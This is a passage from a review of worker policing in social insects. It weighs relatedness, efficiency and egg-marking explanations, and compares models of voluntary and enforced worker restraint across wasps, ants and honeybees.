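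Small effects on output can also matter with other numbers of mates. In one example with a single mate, the queen produces 99% of the males if half of the workers police and 100% if all of them do. Policing then spreads if it raises output by 0.1% when half of the workers police and by 0.31% when all of them do. In a similar example with three mates, a loss of output of about 0.2% is enough to prevent policing from spreading. Olejarz and colleagues conclude that the relatedness argument is not robust.

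That conclusion depends heavily on how many police a colony needs. In the first example, half of the workers can secure 99% of the males for the queen, almost as many as all of the workers could. Very few males are therefore at stake, and the required total gain is only 0.25%. If half of the workers could secure only 75% of the males, and efficiency rose in proportion to the number of police, the same condition would require a total gain of about 7%, and relatedness would still matter a good deal.

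Contrary to what the threshold would lead one to expect, the model also shows that policing can spread when the queen mates once and fail when she mates twice. This can happen if a small police force lowers output but a large one raises it, because a single father who carries the gene passes it to all the workers, whereas one of two fathers passes it to only half. Reliable measurements of how policing affects output are rare, so it is hard to say which of these cases real colonies resemble.

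Workers might also police to rear more sisters. When the queen has mated once, workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, and in several ant species they kill male larvae, which makes the brood more female. Foster and Ratnieks (2001), in *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*, assumed that workers cannot tell the sex of a queen-laid egg but can recognise a worker-laid egg, which must be male. Eating that egg wastes almost nothing, while killing a larva wastes some of the food the colony has already given it.

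Suppose that the queen has one mate and lays equal numbers of male and female eggs, and that workers lay half of all the eggs. Three-quarters of the eggs are then male. The model's equations imply that workers would do best with a brood that is 60% female. If they only killed male larvae, they would have to destroy 58% of the brood to reach that ratio. If they had already eaten the worker-laid eggs, they would have to destroy only 17% of the remaining brood. Policing is worthwhile with a single mate if killing a male larva wastes more than about 23% of the investment in a male. When less is wasted, policing evolves only if the queen has more mates, and the threshold returns to two mates when nothing is wasted. The idea works in theory, but the direct evidence that workers kill male larvae comes from ants, so it may not explain the hornet.

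A third possibility is that some workers eat eggs to make room for their own. A worker that replaces a full sister's egg with her own raises her relatedness to the male reared in that cell from 0.375 to 0.5, even if the queen has mated only once. *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* (Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues, 2011) reports that both laying and non-laying workers police in *Dolichovespula*, the genus that includes the tree wasp. But a laying worker would gain even more by replacing one of the queen's male eggs, so this motive does not explain why policing workers spare those eggs. Honeybee colonies also probably have too few laying workers to account for much of the policing.

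### Comparing species

By 2016, according to Olejarz and colleagues, biologists had found worker policing in every species with multiple mating that they had studied, and in about 20% of those with single mating. Olejarz and colleagues object that other researchers count policing in the first group as evidence for the relatedness argument but do not count policing in the second group against it, because they can always attribute it to efficiency. This criticism is fair, though the tally would still be informative if the species were independent. Many are not. All honeybees, for example, probably inherited both multiple mating and policing from the same ancestor.

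The wasps in the table below belong to one subfamily and have broadly similar life cycles. The figures are for colonies with a queen and come from a compilation by Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues in *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp*.

| Species | Effective mates | Males that are workers' sons | Average number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vespula maculifrons* | 7.14 | 0% | 1,000 |
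| German wasp | 2.35 | 0.6% | 1,000 |
| Common wasp | 1.90 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Red wasp | 1.50 | 11% | 57 |
| Tree wasp | 1.15 | 10% | 76 |
| European hornet | 1.11 | 0% | 550 |
| *Dolichovespula maculata* | 1.00 | 21% | 181 |

Wenseleers and colleagues studied the red wasp because queens of closely related species mate with more males, and their workers produce almost no sons. They found that red wasp queens have fewer mates and workers produce more of the sons, as the relatedness argument predicts. However, the red wasp also has much smaller colonies than those relatives, and the hornet does not fit the pattern at all. Even the common wasp misses the threshold slightly, since 1.90 mates per queen make a worker's relatedness to her nephews 0.257, just above her relatedness of 0.25 to her brothers. Hammond and Keller suggest that the ancestor of all these wasps already had worker policing, and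 that *Dolichovespula* later lost or reduced it.

For each of 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, Hammond and Keller calculated how much more closely workers are related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons. In a colony with one queen, this difference is (2r − 1)/4, where r is the relatedness among workers. It ranges from 0.125 if the queen has one mate to −0.1 if she has ten. After correcting for shared ancestry among the species, they found no significant relationship between this difference and the proportion of males that workers produced, and the trend was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Workers were more closely related to other workers' sons in 43 of the species, but in 30 of these they produced less than 10% of the males.

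In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks analysed more than 100 species and reached the opposite conclusion. By their account, worker policing was more common, and workers produced a smaller share of the males, in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons.

The small sample probably explains part of the disagreement. Hammond and Keller had only seven species outside the group of 43. When they divided species into those where relatedness favours workers' sons and those where it does not, correcting for shared ancestry left three independent comparisons. Their main analysis used more of the data and had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. In 2005, Wenseleers and colleagues agreed that there were still too few independent comparisons for a significant result.

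Small errors can also matter, because both of Hammond and Keller's analyses used the logarithm of the workers' share. A difference between 0.6% and 6% therefore counts as much as one between 6% and 60%. Wenseleers and colleagues found that Hammond and Keller had overestimated the share in the German wasp by including a colony that probably contained the offspring of two queens. Only one of its 40 males was definitely a worker's son.

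The two teams also used different kinds of evidence. Hammond and Keller relied on genetic tests of the males, which show how many are workers' sons but not why. Workers' sons may be rare because other workers eat the eggs, because the queen eats them or because workers seldom lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks also included observations of policing, which test the prediction more directly.

The studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Ratnieks and Wenseleers hold that relatedness explains a significant part of the variation between species. But they accept that much remains unexplained, including why workers have few or no sons in many species whose queens mate once, a pattern Hammond and Keller had already found. Relatedness seems to affect how rare workers' sons are, but it cannot explain why they are so often uncommon even in species where relatedness favours them.

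### The Saxon wasp

Comparing colonies of a single species avoids the problems of comparing different species. Some queens of the Saxon wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, mate once and others mate two or three times. If workers could detect the difference, they should police only in colonies with several fathers.

Foster and Ratnieks (2000), in *Facultative worker policing in a wasp*, reported that across nine British colonies, workers had fewer sons where they were less closely related to each other. They kept four of the colonies in glass-sided boxes and watched the wasps lay. Workers laid a large share of the male eggs in all four. In the colony whose queen had mated once, workers' sons were as common among the adults as among the eggs. In the other three, they were significantly rarer among the adults, which suggests that the wasps had eaten many of the workers' eggs.

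For several years this was the only evidence that workers adjust their policing to the queen's mating, and it came from very few colonies. In the compilation by Wenseleers and colleagues, workers' sons are 48% of the males in six colonies whose queens averaged 1.12 effective mates, and 4% in three colonies whose queens averaged 1.99. The theory has difficulty explaining the 4%, because with 1.99 mates a worker is almost exactly as closely related to her nephews as to her brothers, so she gains nothing from policing unless it has some other benefit.

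Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the test in Denmark. They collected 23 nests in the summers of 2006 and 2009 and used the 11 that still had a queen to study who had produced the males. They tested an average of 38 males per nest, dissected the workers and estimated how many eggs the workers were laying. Workers appeared to have laid between 61% and 74% of the male eggs but were the mothers of only 33% of the males, so the wasps had eaten more than half of the workers' eggs.

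Policing depended on how far the nest had developed, not on the queen's number of mates. Workers had produced between 0% and 4% of the males in the three least developed nests, and between 31% and 64% in the other eight. This makes sense if laying by workers is most harmful early in the season, when the colony is still building its workforce. Workers' sons were most common (64%) in the colony with the highest effective number of mates, 2.95, where the theory predicts the fewest. The estimates of policing are less certain than those of parentage, because they assume that each laying worker produces the same number of eggs throughout the season.

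Location also mattered. Workers' sons made up 57% of the males in the upper comb, which has small cells, but only 10% in the lower combs, where the colony also rears new queens. The queen may spend more time on the lower combs and eat more of the workers' eggs there. The British study had not accounted for the stage of the nest or the location of the males, so differences in one or both could have produced its result by chance.

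The Danish sample was also small, but Bonckaert and colleagues calculated that it had a 96% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the British one. When they combined the two data sets, for a total of 20 colonies, the correlation with relatedness was close to zero. They acknowledge that British and Danish wasps might really behave differently, but their results leave little reason to rely on the original finding.

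Saxon wasps may be unable to tell how many mates their queen has had. Bonckaert and colleagues measured 56 hydrocarbons on the workers' bodies and found that the scents were no more varied in colonies with more fathers. They suggest that workers have generally evolved to respond to the average relatedness in their population and seldom adjust to the relatedness in their own colony. This would explain why comparisons between species can support the theory when comparisons between colonies do not.

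But lack of information cannot be the whole explanation. Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which the share of males that are workers' sons varies between colonies in ways that contradict the relatedness argument. In three of the four, colony sex ratios vary with relatedness as predicted, so the workers evidently have some information about kinship that they do not use when policing.

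## How do workers tell queen-laid from worker-laid eggs?

A worker that eats other workers' eggs needs some way to spare the queen's. Honeybee workers probably don't tell the eggs apart by sight, because the two kinds look alike even in electron microscope images at 2,500 times magnification. The difference is more likely to be chemical. A useful chemical mark has to differ reliably between the two kinds of egg, be detectable by workers, and be hard to copy. A worker whose eggs carried the queen's mark could have sons despite policing, and any gene that helped her do so would spread.

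### The Florida carpenter ant

The best-understood egg mark is that of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. Each colony has one queen, who mates once, so relatedness gives workers no reason to prefer her sons to other workers' sons. But workers in large colonies destroy worker-laid eggs.

A queen's eggs carry a blend of hydrocarbons similar to the one on her body, including some relatively short-chained compounds that become more abundant as she lays more eggs. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, found that these compounds made up a median of 35% of the hydrocarbons on eggs from queens of large colonies, but only 3% on worker-laid eggs. When Endler and colleagues (2004) coated worker-laid eggs with queen hydrocarbons, workers destroyed fewer of them than of untreated worker-laid eggs. Workers therefore use the blend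 to tell the eggs apart, although it is not clear which of its compounds matter.

Moore and Liebig also tested 15 colonies at different stages of growth. They gave workers eggs from three sources and counted the survivors after 24 hours. The table shows median survival.

| Who laid the eggs | Colonies of 60–80 workers | Colonies of over 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| The colony's own queen | 100% | 100% |
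| A queen from another large colony | 100% | 60% |
| Workers | 90% | 0% |

Relatedness does not change as a colony grows, so it cannot explain why policing appears only later. Lost labour does not explain it either, since it harms small colonies most and should make policing strictest there. Moore and Liebig suggest that laying is so harmful in a young colony that workers have no incentive to try. Alternatively, policing may be too risky. A young queen lays few eggs, and the short-chained compounds make up only about 12% of the hydrocarbons on them. Workers from large colonies destroy such eggs as often as worker-laid ones, so a worker that policed as strictly in a young colony might eat her own queen's eggs.

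### Learned and innate recognition

Workers may recognise the queen's mark innately, or they may learn what eggs usually smell like and destroy any that smell different. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, found evidence for both.

The researchers first kept groups of 350 workers from large colonies with queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs for nine weeks. At the start, no more than 4% of worker-laid eggs survived a day in any group. By the end, 77% survived with workers that had lived with worker-laid eggs, compared with 24% and 18% in the other two treatments. Most queen-laid eggs survived throughout. The experiment shows that workers can learn to accept worker-laid eggs, but it does not show how accurately colonies normally tell the two kinds apart, because the researchers excluded 16 colonies that did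 not discriminate sharply at the start.

In a second experiment, newly emerged workers that had never touched an egg spent 60 days with one kind of egg or with none. The table shows how many eggs survived when the researchers then tested these workers.

| Eggs the workers had lived with | Queen-laid eggs surviving | Worker-laid eggs surviving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Queen-laid | 92.5% | 65.0% |
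| Worker-laid | 97.1% | 100% |

Workers with no experience of eggs accepted both kinds. Only those that had lived with queen-laid eggs destroyed many worker-laid ones, so rejection seems to depend on learning. Workers that had lived only with worker-laid eggs still accepted queen-laid eggs at the first encounter, which Moore and Liebig attribute to an innate response to the queen's pheromone. That inference assumes these workers would have rejected other unfamiliar eggs, which nobody tested.

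Young colonies provide better evidence, because their workers have encountered only the weakly marked eggs of a young queen. When Moore and Liebig gave them eggs from a related species, *C. tortuganus*, only 12% survived, compared with 78% of worker-laid eggs from their own species. These workers will destroy eggs that smell wrong, so they probably tolerate worker-laid eggs because those resemble their own queen's. An innate response would explain why, in the 2010 experiment, they also accepted the strongly marked eggs of an established queen, which smell quite different from any they had encountered.

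Workers from large colonies could learn to accept the other species' eggs. After two weeks of exposure, 80% of these eggs survived, compared with 35% among workers that had received their own species' queen-laid eggs.

*C. floridanus* is a good example of how an egg mark works, but it is less certain that policing in this ant evolved to stop workers from breeding. Workers are very unlikely to lay while a fertile queen is present. Even without one, they take about 60 days to produce their first eggs, and between 32% and 58% of queenless groups laid none within 160 days. Moore and Liebig suggest that workers may simply follow a general rule of destroying unfamiliar eggs.

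### How hard is the mark to copy?

A worker might need only one change in her chemistry to copy a mark made of a single compound. Van Zweden, Heinze and colleagues (2009), in *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals*, tested a candidate for such a mark in the ant *Pachycondyla inversa*, the hydrocarbon 3,11-diMeC27. It is more abundant on queen-laid eggs than on worker-laid ones, and workers' antennae respond to it. In laboratory colonies, worker-laid eggs treated with a synthetic version survived about as well as queen-laid eggs.

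The researchers then repeated the experiment in Brazil with freshly collected colonies, and the treatment had no effect. A weaker dose is unlikely to be the reason, because the treatment had raised the proportion of the compound to similar levels in both experiments (26% in the laboratory and 24% in the field). The rest of the blend differed more. In the field colonies, queen-laid eggs also had more of several other long-chained hydrocarbons, and adding one compound was not enough to imitate them. The laboratory colonies had produced far fewer new workers, perhaps because their queens had become less fertile and their eggs less distinctive. Even untreated worker-laid eggs survived more often in the laboratory (40%, compared with 7.5% in the field).

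Van Zweden and colleagues argue that a mark with many components is harder to fake, because a worker would have to change several chemical pathways at once, and nestmates could ignore or attack a worker that overproduced just one component. They also suggest that long-chained compounds take a lot of resources to make, but there are no good estimates of how much. The length of the chains cannot be a general explanation, since the mark in *C. floridanus* consists of shorter chains.

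Hormones might also make copying difficult. In the common wasp, the hydrocarbon 3-MeC29 both inhibits workers' ovaries and marks the queen's eggs. In *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested whether juvenile hormone, which influences the wasps' body scent, also affects this mark. They took two groups of 25 newly emerged workers from each of 13 colonies and treated one group with methoprene, a synthetic substitute for the hormone, and the other with solvent alone. After a week, they put the groups' combs side by side in a part of the colony that still had the queen and about 100 workers.

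The treated workers laid more eggs, and those eggs had more 3-MeC29 and smelled slightly more like queen-laid eggs. The colonies destroyed a smaller proportion of them within 24 hours. The fitted models imply that, in a typical colony, treated workers laid about 12 times as many eggs as controls and lost about 11% of them, compared with 28% for controls.

Part of that difference may be unrelated to scent, because the same workers had to inspect both combs and may not have got through all the eggs on the fuller one. Policing was also weak throughout the experiment, whereas nearly all the worker-laid eggs that Foster and Ratnieks moved into colonies of the same species were gone within an hour. The evidence that the hormone changes the mark is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change protects the eggs.

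A shared hormone might keep infertile workers from producing the mark, but a fertile worker with more of the hormone would lay more eggs and mark them better, so her eggs might escape policing. Oi and colleagues suggest that she might also smell like a queen and provoke attacks, although it is not known whether common wasp workers attack egg-laying workers. Alternatively, the size of the gland that makes the hormone might limit how much a worker can produce, though they acknowledge that this idea is speculative.

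### The honeybee's missing mark

Biologists first discovered worker policing in honeybees, but they still have not identified the mark that honeybee workers use to tell the eggs apart. The mark is probably on the queen's eggs, since a worker-laid egg is more likely to survive when it touches a queen-laid one. If workers instead responded to a scent on worker-laid eggs, contact with a queen-laid egg should offer little protection.

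Early research pointed to Dufour's gland, which opens into the queen's reproductive tract and could coat the eggs as she lays them. The queen's gland contains long-chain esters that are absent from the glands of ordinary workers. But when researchers put the queen's secretion or synthetic esters on worker-laid eggs, neither protected the eggs. Queen-laid eggs carried only minute amounts of the esters, which may have rubbed off the queen's abdomen.

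Some anarchic and Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, apparently because the eggs carry queen-like compounds, including these esters. But laying workers in ordinary queenless colonies also begin to make queen-like esters, and *The Pheromone Landscape of Apis mellifera* (Gryboś, Staniszewska and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that their eggs carry them. Workers destroyed eggs of this kind in Ratnieks and Visscher's experiment, so the esters may contribute to the mark but do not seem to be enough on their own.

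Queen-laid and worker-laid honeybee eggs have different hydrocarbons, but the difference appears to matter little for policing. Gryboś and colleagues describe the role of Dufour's gland in egg marking as unresolved. *Viral influence on chemical communication in eusocial insects* (Adams, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) does list the esters as helping workers tell the eggs apart, but it is a review and does not overturn the failed test.

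### Are workers only removing dead eggs?

In 2004, Pirk and colleagues proposed that honeybee workers might not need to know who had laid an egg. They had found that worker-laid eggs were less viable than queen-laid ones, and suggested that policing was a form of hygiene in which workers removed dead eggs. If so, workers should also remove dead queen-laid eggs, but Beekman and Oldroyd reported in 2005 that they do not. Workers must therefore be responding to something other than whether the egg is alive. A study of egg viability in the common wasp also concluded that policing was not aimed at hygiene.

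The experiment with dead eggs doesn't rule out a weaker version of the idea, in which workers treat the absence of the queen's mark as a sign of low viability and avoid wasting a cell on the egg. But for low viability alone to explain the seventyfold fall in workers' share of the males between laying and adulthood, a worker-laid egg would have to be about 70 times less likely than a queen-laid egg to produce an adult, even without policing. Queenless colonies usually rear a last batch of males from workers' eggs, which they could hardly do if so few of those eggs were viable.

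Viability also depends on humidity and handling. Wegener, Lorenz and Bienefeld (2010), in *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee*, incubated male eggs at three humidity levels and found that worker-laid eggs were more sensitive to drying out. Moving the eggs with forceps also affected hatching. Some of the difference in viability between queen-laid and worker-laid eggs may therefore reflect how researchers handled and stored them.

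### Mistakes and their cost

Any system that rejects unmarked eggs will sometimes reject the queen's. In the honeybee transfer experiments, workers also killed about half of the queen-laid eggs. Losses on that scale would make policing harmful to the colony. But the researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies, and either the handling or an unfamiliar scent could have made workers less tolerant. Scent might matter a lot, since large carpenter ant colonies usually spared all of their own queen's eggs but destroyed many from other queens.

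Kärcher and Ratnieks (2014), in *Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs*, instead followed queen-laid eggs that nobody had moved. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6% of the eggs in drone cells and 4.1% of those in worker cells. Within three days, the queen had replaced 85% of the eggs missing from drone cells and 61% of those missing from worker cells.

Together, Kärcher and Ratnieks' figures imply that only about 1.4% of the eggs in drone cells and 1.6% of those in worker cells disappeared without a prompt replacement. The figures for the full three days would be somewhat higher. If workers really removed half of the queen's male eggs, and she replaced them at the same rate, 7.5% would go unreplaced, which is about as many male eggs as workers lay. Losing an egg delays the colony somewhat even if the queen replaces it, but the colony has not yet used any food to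 rear a larva.

The lower loss of eggs from worker cells may reflect less strict policing. Workers normally lay in drone cells, so checking worker cells less carefully lets few worker-laid eggs through and spares more of the queen's daughters.

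## Is worker restraint voluntary or enforced?

Policing explains why honeybee workers have so few sons, but not why so few of them lay eggs. A worker can lay again after her nestmates eat her egg. Yet only 0.07% of 10,634 workers from 17 honeybee colonies with a queen had active ovaries, according to figures that Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compiled for *Enforced altruism in insect societies*.

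Ratnieks and Wenseleers call altruism voluntary if selection would favour it without coercion, and enforced if selection favours it because group members coerce one another. Both terms describe the selection acting on workers, not their state of mind. To tell how much of the honeybee's restraint is voluntary, we need to know how many workers would lay eggs if nobody interfered.

### A colony without policing

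Suppose that a colony has e workers that lay and w workers that work, and that layers do no work. If one more worker starts laying, her sons will be about 1/e of the colony's males. They replace average males, to whom she is less closely related. But the colony loses 1/w of its labour, so it rears fewer males and fewer new queens. Under Hamilton's rule, switching to laying pays when:

(1/e)(r_son − r_male) > (1/w)(r_male + r_sister)

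The evolutionarily stable proportion of layers is the one at which the two sides are equal and no worker would gain by switching:

e/(e + w) = (r_son − r_male)/(r_son + r_sister)

In a large colony without policing, workers would lay far more male eggs than the queen, so nearly all the males would be workers' sons. As mentioned earlier, the relatedness values for males then double. A worker's value for her own son becomes 1, and her value for a nephew rises from r/2 to r, where r is her relatedness to other workers. The proportion of layers is then:

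(1 − r)/(1 + r)

This gives 14% if the queen has one mate (r = 0.75), 33% if she has two (r = 0.5) and 54% if she has ten (r = 0.3).

A hypothetical colony of 1,000 workers with ten fathers shows why the honeybee figure is so high. If 100 workers lay, one more layer gains 0.7/100, or 0.007, and loses 0.6/900, or about 0.0007, so the gain is about ten times the loss. If 900 lay, the gain is only 0.0008 and the loss is 0.006. Gain and loss are equal at about 540 layers. The other 460 workers do better by working, and their altruism is voluntary.

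*Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) derives the same formula from a more detailed model that allows for colony size. It gives 56% for the honeybee, but its equation yields 54% for a colony of 35,000 workers with a relatedness of 0.3. A relatedness of 0.28 would explain the difference, whereas colony size does not.

In the formula, a colony's output falls in proportion to the number of layers. Laying certainly reduces output. In three species of wasp, queenless colonies with laying workers produced between 50% and 75% as much as equally large colonies with a queen. In one of them, the prairie yellowjacket, observers never saw a laying worker forage. But output might fall more than proportionally, for example if layers also fight. Wenseleers and colleagues allow for this by making output proportional to (1 − z)^k, where z is the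 proportion of workers that lay. The stable proportion is then (1 − r)/(1 + (2k − 1)r).

Even if k, which measures how sharply laying reduces colony output, is 5, 19% of honeybee workers should lay. k would have to exceed 1,000 for the proportion to fall to 0.1%, and a colony with one laying worker in every 1,000 would then lose more than two-thirds of its output. There is no evidence that laying is nearly that harmful, so kinship alone cannot explain the honeybee's restraint.

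### When laying stops paying

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, calculated how effective policing must be before workers do better by laying no eggs. They call the resulting restraint acquiescence. Selection favours it because enforcement leaves workers too little to gain from trying to breed.

Imagine a colony of n workers in which only the queen lays, and let one worker start laying. Let q be the queen's output of male eggs relative to this worker's, and S the survival of a worker-laid egg relative to a queen-laid one. The worker replaces about S/q of the queen's sons with her own, and each replacement raises her relatedness to a male from 0.25 to 0.5. If she does no work, the colony rears 1/n fewer brothers (0.25) and sisters (r). Laying pays only if:

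0.25 × S/q > (0.25 + r)/n

It therefore stops paying when S falls below:

(1 + 4r)/(n/q)

For the honeybee, the model uses 35,000 workers, a queen that lays 25 times as many male eggs as a laying worker, and a relatedness of 0.3. The critical survival is 2.2/1,400, or 0.16%, so policing must be more than about 99.8% effective. For the European hornet, the model uses 400 workers, a queen that lays 2.5 times as many male eggs as a laying worker, and a relatedness of 0.67. The critical survival is 3.68/160, or 2.3%, so policing must be more than 97.7% effective. The honeybee needs stricter policing mainly because a colony of 35,000 loses very little when one worker is idle.

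In a small enough colony, workers should refrain without any policing. If the queen has one mate, the critical survival reaches 100% when q, the number of male eggs she lays for each one a worker could lay, is a quarter of the number of workers. In a colony of 60 workers, q would have to be 15. This may be why workers seem not to reproduce in young colonies of the Florida carpenter ant, where Moore and Liebig found no policing. However, it is unclear how fertile those workers would be.

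### Is honeybee policing strict enough?

Honeybee policing seems to fall short of the threshold. Wenseleers and Ratnieks estimate that it is 98.4% effective, based on both the survival of transferred eggs and the drop in workers' share of males from egg to adult. Even if workers lay 14% of the male eggs, the highest share consistent with Visscher's data, the second method gives only 99.2%.

Even when policing is 98.4% effective, the only laying worker in a colony would gain about ten times as much as she lost. The model predicts that 49% of workers should lay at that level, hardly fewer than without policing. Workers so outnumber the queen that if half of them laid, they would produce more than 90% of the males even though few of their eggs survived. The predicted proportion of laying workers is still 39% when policing is 99.5% effective and 14% at 99.8%, then drops abruptly to zero as effectiveness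 rises further.

The value of q may be too low. In a colony of 35,000, 0.07% is about 25 workers. If those 25 lay about 7% of the male eggs, as Visscher's data suggest, the queen lays about 300 times as many male eggs as each of them, not 25 times. The threshold then falls to about 98.1%, just below the measured 98.4%, and acquiescence becomes plausible again. But Visscher thought that fewer than four workers could be laying all the workers' eggs, in which case each is much more fertile. The 25 may also lay slowly because they are holding back, in which case their low output is part of the restraint to be explained.

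Attacks on egg-laying workers could also account for the difference. The models include only egg-eating, but honeybee workers also attack nestmates with active ovaries, which could reduce laying further. The size of this effect was unknown when the models were published.

Wenseleers and colleagues favour the honest signal hypothesis, which fits the honeybee only if policing and any other costs make laying unprofitable for workers. If those costs are too small, a worker that could not smell the queen would gain by laying, as the queen control hypothesis predicts.

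Both 2004 models also treat policing as fixed, although in reality it would evolve along with laying. If workers stopped laying altogether, policing workers would have no worker-laid eggs to remove but would still sometimes eat the queen's by mistake. Selection might then reduce policing until laying became advantageous again. Olejarz and colleagues let policing evolve but treated worker sterility as a separate phenomenon. A model in which policing and laying both evolve might settle at a low level of laying, which would resemble real colonies more closely than complete restraint does.

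### Ten species compared

If policing causes restraint, fewer workers should lay eggs in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in nine wasp species and the honeybee, the only species with data on relatedness, policing and the proportion of workers that lay. They counted a worker as a layer if her largest egg cell was at least half the size of a mature egg.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Layers with a queen | Layers without a queen |
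|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Dolichovespula media* | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
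| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, a smaller proportion of workers laid eggs in species with stricter policing (a correlation of −0.94). The correlation remained strong after Wenseleers and Ratnieks corrected for shared ancestry. More workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82), which is the opposite of what voluntary altruism predicts. This is probably because policing tends to be stricter where relatedness is low.

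Much of the first correlation depends on the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, which has by far the weakest policing and the most egg-laying workers. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.71, which is still substantial for nine species. Some individual estimates are also fragile. The hornet appears to exceed its threshold of 97.7%, but its estimate would have been 96% if two of the 79 transferred worker-laid eggs had survived instead of one.

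Other differences between the species could explain part of the pattern. The honeybee and the common and German wasps have large colonies as well as strict policing. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested whether fewer workers lay in species whose queens are much larger than the workers, as might happen if such workers are less able to breed. The correlation was −0.60 (P = 0.07), and they concluded that workers in all ten species were equally able to breed, which is too strong a conclusion for such a small sample. The correlation between policing and relatedness was also −0.60, but they accepted it as significant by using a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction.

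Cause and effect could also be reversed, because workers may find a larger share of the eggs when there are few. This seems less likely when the estimates are based on eggs that researchers added, as in most of the honeybee and hornet evidence.

The theory predicts differences between species better than it predicts how many workers lay eggs. In *Polistes chinensis*, 32% of workers had active ovaries with a queen present, more than twice the 14% that the model predicts without any policing. In 2004, Wenseleers and colleagues had cited a figure of 14% for the same species and noted that it matched the prediction exactly. The later figure of 32% comes from only 125 workers, so neither is strong evidence about the exact level.

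### Colonies without a queen

Policing eventually stops in colonies that have lost their queen and cannot replace her. These colonies rear males but no new queens, so egg-laying by workers no longer reduces the number of sisters reared. The stable proportion of workers that lay therefore rises to 1 − r, where r is the relatedness between workers. This is 25%, 50% or 70% if the queen had mated with one, two or ten males.

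Here, fewer workers laid eggs in species with higher relatedness (correlation −0.79), as Hamilton's rule predicts. This is the best evidence in the comparison that kinship restrains workers when nobody polices them.

In the honeybee, 36.4% of 700 workers from seven colonies had active ovaries 31 days after queen removal, when laying peaked. The prediction for a queenless colony is 70%, so only about half as many workers laid as predicted. Ratnieks and Wenseleers round the observed figure to 40% and describe it as close to the predicted 54%, but that prediction applies to a colony with a queen. In every species except *Polistes chinensis*, the observed proportion was between about a quarter and three-fifths of the prediction.

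Greater harm from laying could explain the shortfall. If k is 4, the model predicts 37% in queenless honeybee colonies, almost exactly the observed figure. The same value gives 23% for a colony with a queen and no policing, which is still more than 300 times the observed 0.07%. Even with this correction, the gap still suggests that something other than kinship restrains honeybee workers.

Showing that policing restrains workers is harder, because removing a queen changes many other things. Her pheromone disappears, and after a few weeks so do her larvae, whose pheromones also inhibit workers' ovaries. *Queen and young larval pheromones impact nursing and reproductive physiology* notes that workers with active ovaries are common in colonies that have a queen but no brood, and in colonies whose brood nest is shrinking before swarming. *Queen Loss Remodels Brain Dopamine and Hormonal Pathways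 During Worker Ovary Activation* (2026) reports that losing the queen also alters workers' hormones and brain dopamine pathways.

*Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Honey Bee Workers with Varying Life Expectancies* (2025) points out that a permanently queenless colony has no replacement workers and will collapse, so its remaining workers have their last chance to breed. Saving energy for future work has little value. The model captures part of this by leaving out new queens, but it does not include the colony's coming collapse.

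Losing a queen does not always lead to more laying in wasps. In *Dolichovespula norwegica*, about 8% of workers had active ovaries whether or not the colony had a queen, although policing in this species is 94% effective. The Saxon wasp also showed almost no change. The largest increases were in the honeybee and in the common and German wasps, which are among the species that police most strictly. This fits acquiescence, but those species may also respond most strongly to the queen's scent.

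### Selection rather than fear

Wenseleers and Ratnieks write that workers give up reproduction in response to the threat of having their eggs killed, and they compare this to better law enforcement reducing antisocial behaviour. The comparison works for incentives but is misleading about the mechanism. People can obey a law because they expect to be punished, whereas a honeybee worker can refrain from laying without ever having laid an egg or seen another worker eat one.

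Egg-eating leaves the laying worker unharmed but with few or no sons, so any genes that made her lay in the presence of a queen become rarer. Over many generations, workers can evolve to keep their ovaries inactive when they detect a queen or her brood. The same reasoning can apply to larvae that might develop as queens. In a few species of ants and stingless bees, workers have since lost their ovaries, but it is unknown whether policing caused this.

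Some of a honeybee worker's restraint is set while she is a larva, before she could learn anything from policing. *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites* describes workers that developed as larvae without the queen's mandibular pheromone. As adults, they have more ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, and their ovaries become active even in a colony with a queen.

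Adult workers can also adjust their reproductive state to their surroundings. *Social Context and Reproductive Potential Affect Worker Reproductive Decisions* reports that fertile bumblebee workers' ovaries partly regressed within seven days of the workers' return to their mother's colony. In another bumblebee species, *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee* (2025) reports more ovary activation in colonies kept at 90 workers than in those kept at 30. This fits the models, which predict more laying in larger colonies when policing is the same, but crowding could also have caused it. Neither response requires a worker to remember losing eggs.

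In some ants, direct attacks by nestmates can make an egg-laying worker's ovaries regress, which coerces her within her own lifetime, whereas egg-eating can produce restraint without affecting the restrained worker.

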